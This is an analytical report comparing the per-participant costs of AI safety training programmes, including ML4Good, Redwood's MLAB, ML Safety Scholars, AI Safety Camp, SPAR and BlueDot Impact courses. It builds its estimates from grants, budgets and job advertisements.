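There was at least one other grant. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records £114,504 ($140,382) awarded in January 2025, also for in-person bootcamps. Adding all of it to one year's share of the June grant gives $617,800, or $2,570 per participant. That is too high if the January grant paid for bootcamps in the first half of 2025 and the June grant paid for later ones. In that case, the two grants cover 30 months and about 600 participants, at $1,825 each. That leaves only $100 per participant for permanent staff, so ML4Good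 would have needed a third source of money.

It may be safer to estimate the full cost from its parts. If each of the two employees costs $70,000 a year including taxes, and other overheads come to $30,000, they add $170,000 a year, or about $710 per participant. These inputs are guesses, but they are modest for Western Europe. They bring the full cost to about $2,430 per participant, with a reasonable range of $2,000 to $2,600. The direct cost therefore leaves out roughly a seventh to a third of the full cost.

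The gap also depends on the number of bootcamps. With six a year instead of 12, the same $170,000 would add $1,420 per participant, raising the full cost per participant to $3,140. Oliveira thought ML4Good's bootcamps had probably cost more in its early days, when people organised them one at a time and had no routines.

A donor who wants to pay for a thirteenth bootcamp can still use the €30,000 figure, provided the two employees can take on the work. They may not be able to, since Oliveira described running several bootcamps at once as very difficult and said her own disorganisation sometimes led to mistakes. A third employee would cost $70,000, as much as two more bootcamps.

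These figures may be slightly out of date. The four additional European bootcamps that ML4Good announced for summer 2026 were still free and eight days long, but each now had a technical track and a governance and strategy track. Splitting 20 people between two tracks could require more teachers, who were already the largest expense.

### Redwood Research's MLAB

Several of these bootcamps were modelled on the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, held in Berkeley. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered each participant three weeks of teaching, with free flights, housing and food and the use of a desktop computer. Redwood expected about 20 people, and 28 took part in January 2022. *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* offered similar terms to about 40 people that August,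 and competitive pay for teaching assistants. Neither call mentioned a stipend for participants.

These terms resemble ARENA's, but Redwood's tax return doesn't have enough detail to work out MLAB's cost. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows spending of $12.8 million in 2022. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* presents the same return in more detail and lists MLAB as one of three programmes, alongside Redwood's research and its shared office, Constellation, but gives no separate amount for it. The $601,682 spent on travel comes to about $8,850 per person across 28 participants and 40 expected ones, but it includes the researchers' own trips, and Redwood may have entered the bootcamp's housing under another heading.

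One grant gives a rough idea of what similar bootcamps cost in the United States. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists $284,629 in January 2023 for bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and for a student research programme at Harvard and MIT. That is about $7,100 per participant if the bootcamps had 40 participants in total, or $4,700 if they had 60, and subtracting the research programme's share would lower both figures. These participant numbers are assumptions, so the grant is consistent with a cost somewhat below ARENA's but doesn't establish it.

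### ML Safety Scholars

In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran ML Safety Scholars, a fully remote programme mostly for undergraduates. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* promised a $4,500 stipend to everyone who completed the programme. At nine or ten weeks, it was longer than an ordinary bootcamp, but it taught a set course and about half of its graduates worked more than 30 hours a week.

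The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the programme a budget of $330,000, of which $4,800 was fixed and the rest varied with the number of students. The budget figure comes from a model that treats the programme as if it had not happened yet, so it may differ from the final accounts.

Woodside, who managed the programme, reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that it admitted just over 100 students, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The budget comes to about $3,170 per student admitted and $5,240 per graduate. The choice of figure matters far more here than for ARENA, because everyone who started ARENA 7.0 completed the survey on the last day.

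The 63 stipends would have cost between $252,000 and $283,500, or 76% to 86% of the budget, depending on how many graduates skipped the optional final project and received $500 less. That left at most $78,000 for teaching assistants and everything else, or about $750 per student admitted. The budget was enough only because many students left early. If all 104 had finished with the full stipend, stipends alone would have cost $468,000.

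The budget probably left out Woodside's own time, given how small the fixed costs were, and if so the true cost was higher than $330,000. He spent at least 30 hours a week on the programme while it ran. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund supported him for the first half of his work, and the Center for AI Safety employed him for the second half.

The stipend attracted people who couldn't otherwise have taken part, and most graduates said they would not have done the programme without it. Woodside considered this well worth the side effects. Five graduates said money was their main reason for joining, and at least two other students seem to have enrolled intending to plagiarise every assignment. Those two were expelled and received no stipend. The programme has since closed, and the Center for AI Safety expected the online course that replaced it to be more cost-effective.

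### The Finnish bootcamp

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp paid participants no stipend. They spent five weeks working through ARENA's material online, then met in Finland for a week of research projects. The organisers, a doctoral student in mathematics and an undergraduate in computer science, published their expenses in *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*.

| Item | Total | For each of 12 participants |
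|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | €3,500 | €290 |
| Meals and snacks | €3,000 | €250 |
| Computing and model access | €2,000 | €170 |
| Coding test, sauna and other small items | €800 | €70 |
| Total | €9,300 | €775 |

The list leaves out two important costs, travel and the organisers' own work. The organisers chose participants partly for their willingness to fly to Finland at their own expense, though they put whatever remained of the budget towards travel. They started without salaries. Just before the project week, a grant from Open Philanthropy provided small ones, on top of bonuses from the Finnish Center for Safe AI. The doctoral student was available online to help participants for three or four hours a day, or 75 to 100 hours over five weeks of five days. At an assumed €30 an hour, that would add €190 to €250 per participant, not counting recruitment, planning or time on site.

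A second bootcamp would be hard to run on this budget without equally willing people. The organisers said they had severely underestimated the workload and advised others not to combine it with other commitments, as they had done. One of them paid for computing out of his own pocket, adding small amounts at a time. During the project week the balance ran out overnight, and several participants lost experiments and some data.

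### Whether the stipend or the location costs more

The Finnish programme saved money by running five of its six weeks online. Accommodation and meals for the one on-site week came to about €540 ($620) per participant, or 70% of the spending listed in its accounts. At the same rate, holding the other five weeks on site would have added €2,700 per participant, raising the total from €775 to nearly €3,500. The organisers would also have needed a classroom for those weeks.

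ML Safety Scholars paid students a stipend of $500 a week, a little less than the Finnish bootcamp spent on each participant's accommodation and food. Fellowship stipends are higher. MATS fellows received $12,000 for ten weeks in summer 2024, or $1,200 a week, about twice the Finnish figure. Running a program in person also adds travel, a venue and often more staff, so the full cost of meeting in person is harder to isolate.

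ML4Good's cheapest bootcamp cost €400 less per participant than the average, though part of that saving may have come from having fewer teaching assistants rather than from the location. A stipend of $500 a week would add about €500 per participant over eight days, so moving from an average venue to the cheapest one would not quite cover it.

Running a longer bootcamp in an expensive city can add more to the cost per participant than a student stipend would. ARENA's 2025 grant comes to about $515 per participant per teaching day, compared with ML4Good's full cost of $250 to $325. The average ARENA participant gets 24 teaching days, so the difference adds up to $4,600 to $6,400. A stipend for the same 4.8 weeks would cost $2,400 at the rate ML Safety Scholars paid, or about $5,800 at MATS's rate. London rents explain only part of the difference. ARENA also pays for long-haul flights, curriculum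 writing, and housing on weekends when it doesn't teach. ML4Good mostly avoids the weekend expense by running its course over eight consecutive days.

No organisation has published the costs of the same bootcamp with and without a stipend, or in two cities with the same staff, so these comparisons give only rough estimates of how stipends and location affect costs. They suggest that ARENA could pay some participants a stipend and still cost less than fellowships. If half of them received $500 a week, the average cost per participant would rise by about $1,200, or 10%.

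## Remote project programmes

AI Safety Camp spent $189,000 on its tenth edition, or about $1,260 for each of roughly 150 participants. SPAR probably costs its funders about the same or less, although its spending is hard to separate from that of Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it. Both cost a small fraction of the $12,350 per participant that ARENA spends on its bootcamps. Much of the saving comes from unpaid work. Including the value of mentors' and mentees' time, SPAR costs about $8,500 per mentee, and funders pay less than a tenth of that.

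### AI Safety Camp's tenth edition

AI Safety Camp published two budgets for this edition when it had run out of money, and later added what it had actually spent.

| Item | Low-budget plan | Normal plan | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Organisers | $56,000 | $126,000 | $110,000 |
| Stipends | none | $185,000 | $76,000 |
| Teams' expenses | none | none | $2,000 |
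| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 | $189,000 |

The normal plan paid three organisers $7,000 a month each for six months. It also gave stipends of $1,500 to each of 40 research leads, who propose and run the projects, and $1,000 to each of 125 team members. That comes to about $1,900 per person for the 165 leads and team members, or $780 without the stipends.

Under the low-budget plan, two organisers would have worked for four months. They would have started the projects and then left the teams to work on their own, with no time to evaluate or improve the camp. The organisers gave no number of participants for this plan, but with the same 165 people it would have cost about $350 each.

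The camp ended up hosting 32 projects. The organisers' spending breakdown gives no headcount, but the ninth edition had about 150 people on 29 projects. The tenth would have had about 165 people at that ratio, or about 130 at the ratio in the normal plan, and 150 is a reasonable middle guess. The range of 130 to 165 implies an actual cost of between $1,150 and $1,450 per participant.

Without stipends, the cost was about $750 per participant, close to the planned $780. The organisers saved money mainly by giving stipends only to research leads and people in low-income countries.

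The donations AI Safety Camp listed while its tenth edition was running would have understated this cost. They came to $103,000, or $690 for each of 150 people. The camp spent another $86,000 on the edition, which must have come from later gifts or older reserves.

### How the cost per project changes with scale

In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, asked for up to $300,000 and described what four funding levels would pay for. The camp expected to have at least $21,000 left over from earlier editions.

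| Donations | Projects | Donations per project | Per project, with the $21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | $1,500 | $3,600 |
| $40,000 | 25 | $1,600 | $2,440 |
| $70,000 | 35 | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| $300,000 | 40 | $7,500 | $8,030 |

In the smallest version of the camp, two organisers would receive $18,000 each to support ten projects without running a full edition. At the next step up, the same two people would handle 25 projects for $30,500 each, and the total cost per project would fall by a third. The cost per project rises at every step if only donations are counted, but that excludes leftover money, which would have paid for more than half of the smallest version.

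A third organiser would then add $30,000 to the camp's costs and make room for ten more projects. Those projects would cost $3,000 each, more than the average for the first 25. Organisers' pay rises in steps, so the cost per project is lowest just before the camp needs to hire someone.

The last step is mostly stipends, which AI Safety Camp's organisers ranked last among their funding priorities. The extra $230,000 would have covered stipends for everyone who wanted one, including people on the first 35 projects, so dividing it by the five additional projects would not give the cost of adding each one. The organisers expected to manage those five without a fourth colleague, because participants with stipends would need less help from them. Without the stipends, 40 projects would have cost about $2,280 each.

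With four people per project, which is close to the ratio in the tenth edition's plan, the middle two steps come to $610 and $650 per participant. These are the best figures for the camp's cost without stipends when it pays its organisers for about four months.

The appeal raised $45,115, a little more than the camp needed for 25 projects. AI Safety Camp then reported 19 research projects and 10 projects on stopping or pausing AI development for its next edition, the eleventh, judging by the timing. If the camp had only this money and the leftover $21,000, it spent about $2,280 per project, or $570 per participant.

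The camp probably had more money than that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 depended on other donors matching it. If the other $90,000 all went to the eleventh edition, the cost rises to about $5,400 per project, or $1,350 per participant. Some of it may have gone to later editions, so the true cost is probably between this and the lower estimate.

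AI Safety Camp's funding target for its twelfth edition was $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. With 30 projects, that is $4,200 per project, or about $1,050 per participant. In January 2026, with 41 days left, its appeal on Manifund had raised nothing towards its $20,000 minimum, so the edition may have run on less.

### What keeps the price down

AI Safety Camp saves money on venues and flights by meeting online. The organisers said they might bring back an in-person version, depending partly on an outside evaluation by Arb Research, but they didn't publish a budget for one. The Finnish bootcamp spent about $620 per participant on a week's accommodation and food, according to its accounts. If the camp's costs were similar, even one week in person would nearly double its spending per participant, excluding stipends, and flights would cost extra.

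The camp also saves on supervision and selection. Research leads recruit their own teams, writing the application questions and interviewing candidates. Before the camp adopted this system, the organisers spent more time on team applications than on anything else. The tenth edition received 405 applications, which would have taken one person more than three weeks at 20 minutes each. The leads still have to do that work, but most of them receive no more than $1,500 for the whole project.

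Because leads run the teams, the camp doesn't need established researchers as mentors. This makes it easier to expand than a fellowship, but participants may get less guidance from experts. The organisers look for people who could become well-known researchers, and help these people plan their projects.

AI Safety Camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard, which also saves time. When the organisers were volunteers, they turned down a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest, and said they wanted to be more selective. For the eleventh edition, one organiser gave detailed feedback on 31 research proposals and accepted 19. Reviewing proposals this carefully adds to the workload of a very small team. The camp told a prospective donor that organisers already spend more than half their time on communication and logistics.

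### Unpaid and underpaid organisers

The ninth edition cost funders even less, because its organisers were not paid while they ran it. Earlier grants had come partly from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, so the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return money. It also froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two ran the edition for about 150 people. The camp still had $99,000 that a funder had earmarked for stipends, so the edition cost funders at most about $660 per participant, plus a little for software.

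The organisers' own rate of $7,000 a month gives a more realistic figure. At that rate, two people would have cost $56,000 ($370 per participant) for four months or $84,000 ($560 per participant) for six. Adding the stipends brings the total to between $1,030 and $1,220 per participant, so the organisers contributed between a third and a half of the edition's cost.

Funders could not count on that contribution again. AI Safety Camp's organisers said they had no savings left to live on and would not run a tenth edition without funding. They later raised money for back pay and the next edition's salaries, so donors ended up paying at least part of the cost a year later.

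Even $7,000 a month, or $84,000 a year, is modest pay. Kairos offered between $90,000 and $150,000 a year for a generalist in autumn 2025. At $10,000 a month, the middle of that range, the work that cost the tenth edition $110,000 would have cost $157,000, or about $310 more per participant.

The eleventh edition's plan also relied on the organisers' goodwill. At $7,000 a month, the $30,500 for each organiser covers a little over four months, whereas the normal plan for the tenth edition allowed six. If the two organisers each worked six months, they would do $23,000 of unpaid work in total, or about $230 for each of 100 participants.

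A donor who pays only the lower price of $610 per participant risks losing the organisers who keep it that low. The organisers argued that if they left for other jobs, rebuilding the camp would cost more than keeping it going. That is plausible for a programme with two or three staff, since a newcomer would have to learn how to judge proposals and find research leads. For a funder who expects to support several editions, about $1,100 per participant, excluding stipends, is a safer planning figure. It covers three people working for six months at $10,000 a month each, divided among 165 participants.

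### SPAR and Kairos

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs mentees with researchers who already have a project planned. When Kairos launched in 2024, it took over SPAR and a programme for people who run university AI safety groups. In autumn 2025 SPAR had 309 mentees on 80 projects, almost four per project, according to Kairos. In spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects. Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 mentees in the next round, about five times as many as when it took over SPAR.

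Open Philanthropy's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* records a grant of $189,350 for SPAR alone. The grant was awarded to SPAR itself, so it probably dates from before Kairos took over or soon after. SPAR then had about 100 mentees a round, so the grant came to about $1,900 per mentee if it paid for one round, or about $950 if it paid for two. Both figures are probably too high for today's programme, whose staff serve several times as many people.

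The other grants are much less informative about SPAR. Good Ventures lists $886,285 to Kairos for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups, which is separate from SPAR. It also lists $195,000 for general support, which Kairos could spend on any of its work. Kairos's income also includes money it passes on to others. Open Philanthropy closed its own funding programme for university AI safety groups and handed most of that work to Kairos, which had distributed more than $1.4 million by autumn 2025. Dividing Kairos's total income by the number of SPAR mentees would therefore count the university groups' budgets as a cost of research training.

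Staff numbers give a better estimate for autumn 2025. Kairos still had only three people in January 2026. This estimate assumes that each cost $150,000 a year including taxes and benefits, in line with the salaries Kairos advertised, and that the team spent a third to half of its time on SPAR. With two rounds a year, staff would cost $75,000 to $112,500 a round, or $240 to $360 for each of 309 mentees. Kairos also advertised for a part-time contractor at $25 to $45 an hour. Even ten hours a week for eight weeks at the top rate would add only $12 per mentee.

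Research expenses are harder to guess. Kairos let projects in the spring 2026 round apply for up to $30,000, and 80 projects spending that much would cost about $7,800 per mentee. Actual spending must have been far lower, since Kairos said SPAR had a low marginal cost per participant and that it had been holding down variable costs such as computing. An average of $1,000 to $3,000 per project would add $260 to $780 per mentee.

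Together these come to between $500 and $1,150 per mentee, excluding general overheads. The range depends on assumptions about staff time and computing that only Kairos could check, so a funder should treat it as a rough estimate and ask Kairos for its budget.

SPAR will probably cost more from now on. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. If SPAR has 1,000 mentees a year, the whole grant would come to $25,000 per mentee, but Kairos also has to pay for workshops, university groups, a new incubator and a staff that had already grown to 12. If a tenth of the grant went to SPAR, the cost would be $2,500 per mentee.

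Kairos plans to spend more on the programme. It wants to stop limiting its spending on computing and to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors. Kairos' job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, offers a salary of $170,000 to $230,000 and mentions possible stipends for mentors and mentees. With 1,000 mentees a year, a head on $200,000 and two research managers on $150,000 each would add $500 per mentee. A stipend of $1,000 per mentee, the amount AI Safety Camp gives team members, would add twice that.

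### What the unpaid hours are worth

SPAR pays neither its mentees nor its mentors, though some employers may let their staff mentor during working hours. The estimate here assumes that mentees could earn $35 an hour elsewhere, the middle of the range Kairos offered its contractor. For mentors, it uses the same $100 an hour as earlier, which equals a salary of about $200,000 a year. That may be too high for some mentors, because SPAR accepts people with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student.

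SPAR (2025) scheduled its autumn round for just under 14 weeks, and the next spring round lasted just under 13. Over 13 weeks, a mentee working 12.5 hours a week, the middle of SPAR's range, contributes about 160 hours, worth $5,700. A mentor working six hours a week contributes 78 hours, worth $7,800, or $2,000 for each of the 3.9 mentees on an average project. If Kairos spends $800 per mentee, the total cost per mentee is $8,500.

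The table applies the same wages to other programmes. It assumes that AI Safety Camp's participants, including research leads, work ten hours a week, and that MATS mentors work as many hours a week as SPAR mentors. The cost to society excludes stipends to avoid double-counting.

| Programme | Hours per participant | Funder's cost | Participant's time | Mentors' time | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
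| AI Safety Camp, tenth edition | 130 | $1,260 | $4,550 | none | $5,300 |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | about 160 | $800 | $5,700 | $2,000 | $8,500 |
| ARENA, 2025 grant | about 190 | $12,350 | $6,700 | none | $19,100 |
| MATS, summer 2024 | 400 | $39,000–46,500 | $14,000 | $2,700 | $43,700–49,200 |

A MATS fellow costs funders roughly 50 to 60 times as much as a SPAR mentee. The cost to society is five to six times as high, but a fellow trains for more than twice as long, so the cost to society per hour of training is about twice as high. AI Safety Camp costs its funders more per participant than SPAR because it pays stipends, but it costs society less because its teams don't use experienced mentors and, on these assumptions, its participants work fewer hours.

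The assumed value of participants' time changes the size of the gap but doesn't close it. At $15 an hour, which might suit undergraduates, a MATS fellow costs society seven or eight times as much as a SPAR mentee. At $100 an hour, which might suit experienced engineers, a fellow costs just under four times as much.

Valuing every participant's time at the same wage probably overstates the cost of remote programmes. Someone who joins SPAR can keep a job or stay in education and give up evenings and weekends, while a MATS fellow has to give up full-time work. If SPAR mentees' hours are worth half as much as MATS fellows', SPAR costs society about $5,700 per participant and MATS costs about eight times that.

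Mentors' time may also cost less than it appears to. SPAR mentors can turn down every applicant, so those who take mentees presumably expect some benefit, such as help with their own research. The $2,000 is still useful to a funder who wants a much larger programme, because the mentors who volunteer first are likely to be those who gain most, and Kairos might have to pay others to take part.

None of these figures include the time people spend applying, most of which goes to unsuccessful applications. SPAR received 6,000 applications for a round in which it expected to accept well over 500 mentees. If each application took two hours and an hour were valued at $35, the applicants' time would be worth $420,000, or $700 per mentee if SPAR accepted 600. That is not far below what Kairos seems to have spent per mentee the year before.

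## Facilitated online courses

BlueDot Impact's online courses probably cost about $700 to $850 per participant. SPAR costs funders about the same per participant but provides far more hours of training. ML Safety Scholars was also remote but cost about four times as much per student, mainly because it paid stipends, as Woodside describes. BlueDot's 2025 grant comes to about $2,140 per participant a year, but much of that money probably isn't spent on courses. Adding a group of eight to an existing course can cost as little as $750 in facilitator pay, if enough good applicants are already waiting.

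### What BlueDot pays for

BlueDot began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, and its courses still work in much the same way. Learners read and write for two or three hours before each session, then spend two hours discussing the material in a group of about eight. Its introductory course, AGI Strategy, is about the development of artificial general intelligence and takes 25 hours over five sessions. Technical AI Safety and Biosecurity each take 30 hours over six sessions.

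BlueDot Impact pays facilitators $250 per session, according to its job advertisement *Facilitator*. It expects three hours of preparation and two of discussion, or $50 an hour. Facilitators with more than one group get $150 per session for each additional group, since they have already prepared.

BlueDot now pays a facilitator $1,500 for a six-session group, almost the same as it used to pay for about twice as many sessions. *Why facilitate?*, published under BlueDot's earlier brand, AI Safety Fundamentals, offered £80 for most weeks of a course that lasted about three months, or £1,180 per group. That is about $1,520 at $1.29 to the pound, the rate at the time of BlueDot's August 2024 grant.

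Curriculum and software cost the same however many people enrol. BlueDot first assembled its courses from existing readings and began writing its own material in 2024. In 2023 it built a site where learners tick off their reading, a video-call system that records attendance, and a tool for switching groups.

The software saved a lot of staff time. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* reports that one person spent three months full-time on the logistics of that year's course, and that by 2024 a course took about a fifth of one person's time. Even so, BlueDot Impact advertised for an *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist*, a full-time contractor to run its main AI safety courses for 16 weeks in early 2025, at £30 to £40 an hour. At 40 hours a week, that is £19,200 to £25,600.

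Selection has also become faster. In 2022, two people took two weeks to assess 450 applications, or about 21 minutes per application. *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a job advertisement by the recruiter Jack & Jill, is for someone who can process more than 100 a day, which allows less than five minutes for each.

### The cost of one more group

Facilitators are the only unavoidable large expense when BlueDot adds a group to an existing course.

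| Course | New facilitator | Facilitator who already has a group | Per learner, in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | $1,250 | $750 | $94–156 |
| Technical AI Safety | $1,500 | $900 | $113–188 |

Assessing applications adds a little to the cost per learner. According to Gaspar's *Why not just send people to BlueDot* (2025), BlueDot accepted 28% of applicants to its alignment course in March 2025, so it needed about 29 applications to fill a group of eight. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Application Reviewer* offered candidates £15 for a half-hour trial task. At that pay rate, assessing 29 applications would cost about $90 at the recent reviewing pace and $400 at the 2022 pace, or $11 to $50 per learner.

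Advertising for learners can cost more than teaching them. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot spent £228 (about $290) on LinkedIn advertisements for each applicant it accepted through them. The equivalent figure for Twitter was £345, and BlueDot accepted nobody through its advertisements on three smaller platforms. If BlueDot had to recruit all eight members of a new technical group through LinkedIn, the group would cost $405 to $480 per learner. BlueDot has since rewritten its advertisements and tried Facebook and Instagram, so its advertising costs may have changed.

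The marginal cost therefore depends on whether BlueDot is short of places or of suitable applicants. Accepting more of the people it now rejects would save on advertising, but would require lower standards or a better way to judge applications. A BlueDot employee told Gaspar they had sometimes been excited about people BlueDot had rejected, often for writing poor applications.

### BlueDot's own figures and the 2024 grant

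BlueDot Impact has published its cost per student for three periods, the last of which is a forecast. Its *Case for support 2024–2026* gives the figures for 2023 and 2024.

| Period | Students | Cost per student | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 alignment course | 342 | £440 | £150,000 |
| 2023 | 800 | £1,200 | £960,000 |
| 2024, forecast | about 3,000 | £550 | £1,650,000 |

BlueDot didn't itemise any of these figures. The £440 per student probably covered more than facilitators, since it comes to £3,520 for a group of eight, three times the later fee for facilitating a group. The cost per student was much higher in 2023, when BlueDot was building software, redesigning its alignment course and creating new courses on governance and pandemics. It expected the cost to fall in 2024 as it taught more people with the same tools.

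In the end, about 2,500 people took part in 2024, according to Gaspar. If BlueDot still spent the planned £1.65 million, the cost per participant was £660, or about $850. If spending fell in proportion to participation, the cost stayed at £550, or about $710.

The direct cost of a course was much lower. BlueDot asked donors for $200,000 to $400,000 to fund one round of a 400-student course, or $500 to $1,000 per student. Facilitating 50 groups of eight would have cost about $62,000 at the rates in *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, a BlueDot job advertisement that offered £9,640 for ten groups. A contractor to run the round would have added $25,000 to $33,000, for a total of $220 to $240 per student. Recruiting every student through LinkedIn would have raised the total to just over $500 per student, about the lowest amount BlueDot asked for. A larger donation would also have helped pay for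 permanent staff, software and curriculum.

The August 2024 grant is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy announced £3,867,018 (about $4.98 million) over two years. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* now lists the same grant as $2,468,511 over two years and notes that the amount changed in February 2025, but gives no reason.

| Reading of the grant | Money per year | Per participant, with 2,500 a year |
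|---|---|---|
| As announced, over two years | $2.49 million | $1,000 |
| As revised, over two years | $1.23 million | $490 |
| As revised, all for the first year | $2.47 million | $990 |

The last reading seems the most likely. The revised amount is within 1% of one year's share of the original, as if Open Philanthropy had cancelled the second year, and a much larger grant followed in June 2025. Spread over two years, the revised grant would have covered only 58% of BlueDot's planned spending for 2024, leaving other donors to cover the rest. The grant works out to $990 per participant, slightly more than the $850 estimated from BlueDot's own figures. The difference is plausible for general support to a growing organisation, although the grant year and the calendar year only partly overlap.

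### How much of the 2025 grant pays for courses

The June 2025 grant is $25,649,888 over three years, also for general support. That is about $8.55 million a year, more than three times the yearly amount announced in 2024.

The number of participants hasn't risen nearly as fast. BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from around the end of 2025, puts the number of people trained since 2022 at more than 6,000, and BlueDot now reports more than 10,000. It therefore trained roughly 4,000 people in 2026, including those on its biosecurity course, compared with a stretch goal of 10,000 for 2025 alone. Dividing $8.55 million by 4,000 gives about $2,140 per participant.

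Dividing the whole $71 million that BlueDot has raised by 10,000 people gives about $7,100 each, which is even more misleading because BlueDot has probably not spent much of the money yet. An older version of its site gave the total raised as $35 million.

BlueDot gives away some of the money as grants. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* announced that BlueDot would raise its maximum grant to $10,000. The limit for these small grants is now $20,000, and BlueDot also gives $20,000 to $200,000 to people who are changing careers, working in media or starting projects. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that BlueDot will give away $4 million in 2026, based on BlueDot's plan to increase an earlier $400,000 tenfold. The recruiter's advertisement mentions plans for more than $5 million.

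BlueDot also planned to open an office in San Francisco, expand from 8 staff to at least 25 and host 10 to 20 founders of new organisations at a time. Even employees who work on courses spend time on other things. BlueDot Impact's *Community & Operations Generalist* allocates about 30% of one job to participants' course experience, 25% to systems, 25% to events and 20% to alumni relationships. Between 30% and 55% of that job therefore supports courses, depending on how much of the systems work is for courses.

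| What the calculation includes | Yearly amount | Per participant, with 4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year's share of the grant | $8.55 million | $2,140 |
| After subtracting $4 million in grants to others | $4.55 million | $1,140 |
| 30–55% of the remainder, for courses | $1.4–2.5 million | $340–630 |

The last row is a rough guess, because one junior job may not reflect how BlueDot divides its budget. The estimate would be too low if other donors paid for BlueDot's grantmaking, which is quite possible given the recent growth in its total fundraising.

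Adding up the likely costs of the courses gives a slightly higher figure, about $700 per participant. Facilitation costs about $140 if each facilitator takes two groups. Advertising adds about $150 if half of participants come through advertisements at the 2024 price. Given its hiring plans, BlueDot might have had about 17 staff on average during 2026. If nine of them worked on courses at $160,000 each, including taxes and benefits, they would add $360. Another $200,000 a year for software and overheads would add $50.

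Staff time is the least certain part of this estimate. If all 17 employees worked only on courses, the cost per participant would be about $1,020. If BlueDot reached 10,000 participants a year with nine staff on courses, it would be about $450. A range of $400 to $1,000 is reasonable for 2026, with $700 as the best single guess. At $700, courses use about a third of the yearly grant.

BlueDot's cost per participant has fallen partly because its courses are shorter. The 2024 alignment course cost $850 for about 60 hours, including a 20-hour project, or $14 an hour. Technical AI Safety costs $700, or $23 an hour. SPAR costs its funders only about $5 an hour because its mentors are unpaid.

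A funder could check these estimates against BlueDot's filed accounts. Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)* lists a deadline of 27 March 2025 for the company's first accounts, which run to 30 June 2024. Those accounts end before the August 2024 grant, so a funder would need later ones to see how BlueDot used that money. Small British companies can also publish a balance sheet without a breakdown of spending, so asking BlueDot for its course budget may be quicker.

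### Applicants, participants and finishers

BlueDot did not record attendance reliably in 2022, and its review of that year's course counts all 342 people who received an offer as participants. The £440 figure is therefore probably the cost per offer. The cost per applicant, with 450 applicants, would be £334.

By 2024 BlueDot had much better records. In the June alignment course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session, the last before the project phase, and 50% submitted a project. BlueDot rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, so 28% of participants produced one. The example below applies those rates to a round of 400 people that costs $300,000, the middle of the range BlueDot gave donors. It estimates the number of applicants from the March 2025 acceptance rate of 28%.

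| People counted | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,430 | $210 |
| Accepted | 400 | $750 |
| Attended session 8 | 268 | $1,120 |
| Submitted a project | 200 | $1,500 |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 112 | $2,680 |

A higher completion rate can sharply reduce the cost per finisher even if the budget stays the same. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024, and later to 50%. At $750 per participant, the cost per completed project would have fallen from $4,410 to $2,080 and then to $1,500. Jones thinks the last improvement probably came from cheap changes, such as giving participants templates, asking them to set weekly goals and keeping them in the same group.

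Dropouts save BlueDot little money unless it merges groups. A facilitator earns $250 per session regardless of attendance, so the cost per person rises from $31 to $50 when attendance falls from eight to five. In the June course, BlueDot broke up some groups that had become too small, but participants and facilitators complained about the disruption.

The 2024 completion rates may not apply to today's courses, which last at most six weeks. Jones suspected that adding one week to the June course had reduced attendance, so shorter courses may retain more learners. But BlueDot now offers the project as a separate 30-hour course with weekly mentoring, and recommends taking AGI Strategy and then Technical AI Safety before it. Someone who takes all three would cost BlueDot $2,100, at $700 per place.

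Including self-paced learners can distort the average in the other direction. BlueDot has a free introductory course that takes about two hours and has no facilitator, so an extra learner costs it almost nothing. If 12,000 people took that course in a year and 4,000 took facilitated ones, dividing the yearly grant by all 16,000 would give about $530 each, a quarter of the original figure, with no change in BlueDot's spending. Many other people read the material without taking a course. One researcher commented on Gaspar's article that he recommends the curriculum far more often than the course.

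### Courses run by volunteers

Volunteers can run a similar course for almost nothing. AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run courses, had taught about 400 people by 2025 for the price of a premium Zoom account, according to Gaspar. If the account cost $200, that works out to 50 cents per learner.

The course is this cheap because volunteers facilitate it. At BlueDot's rate of $50 an hour, paying facilitators for a six-session course would cost $1,500 per group, or $75,000 for 50 groups of eight. That is about $190 per learner, excluding the organisers' time.

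Organisers' time adds more to the cost per learner in a small university group. BlueDot estimates that about 100 student groups run versions of its courses and that local organisers spend hundreds of hours on tasks that software could do. At $35 an hour, 200 hours is worth $7,000, or $175 for each of 40 learners. With facilitation included, volunteers' time is worth about $360 per learner, roughly half of BlueDot's full cost. These groups also use a curriculum that BlueDot paid to develop.

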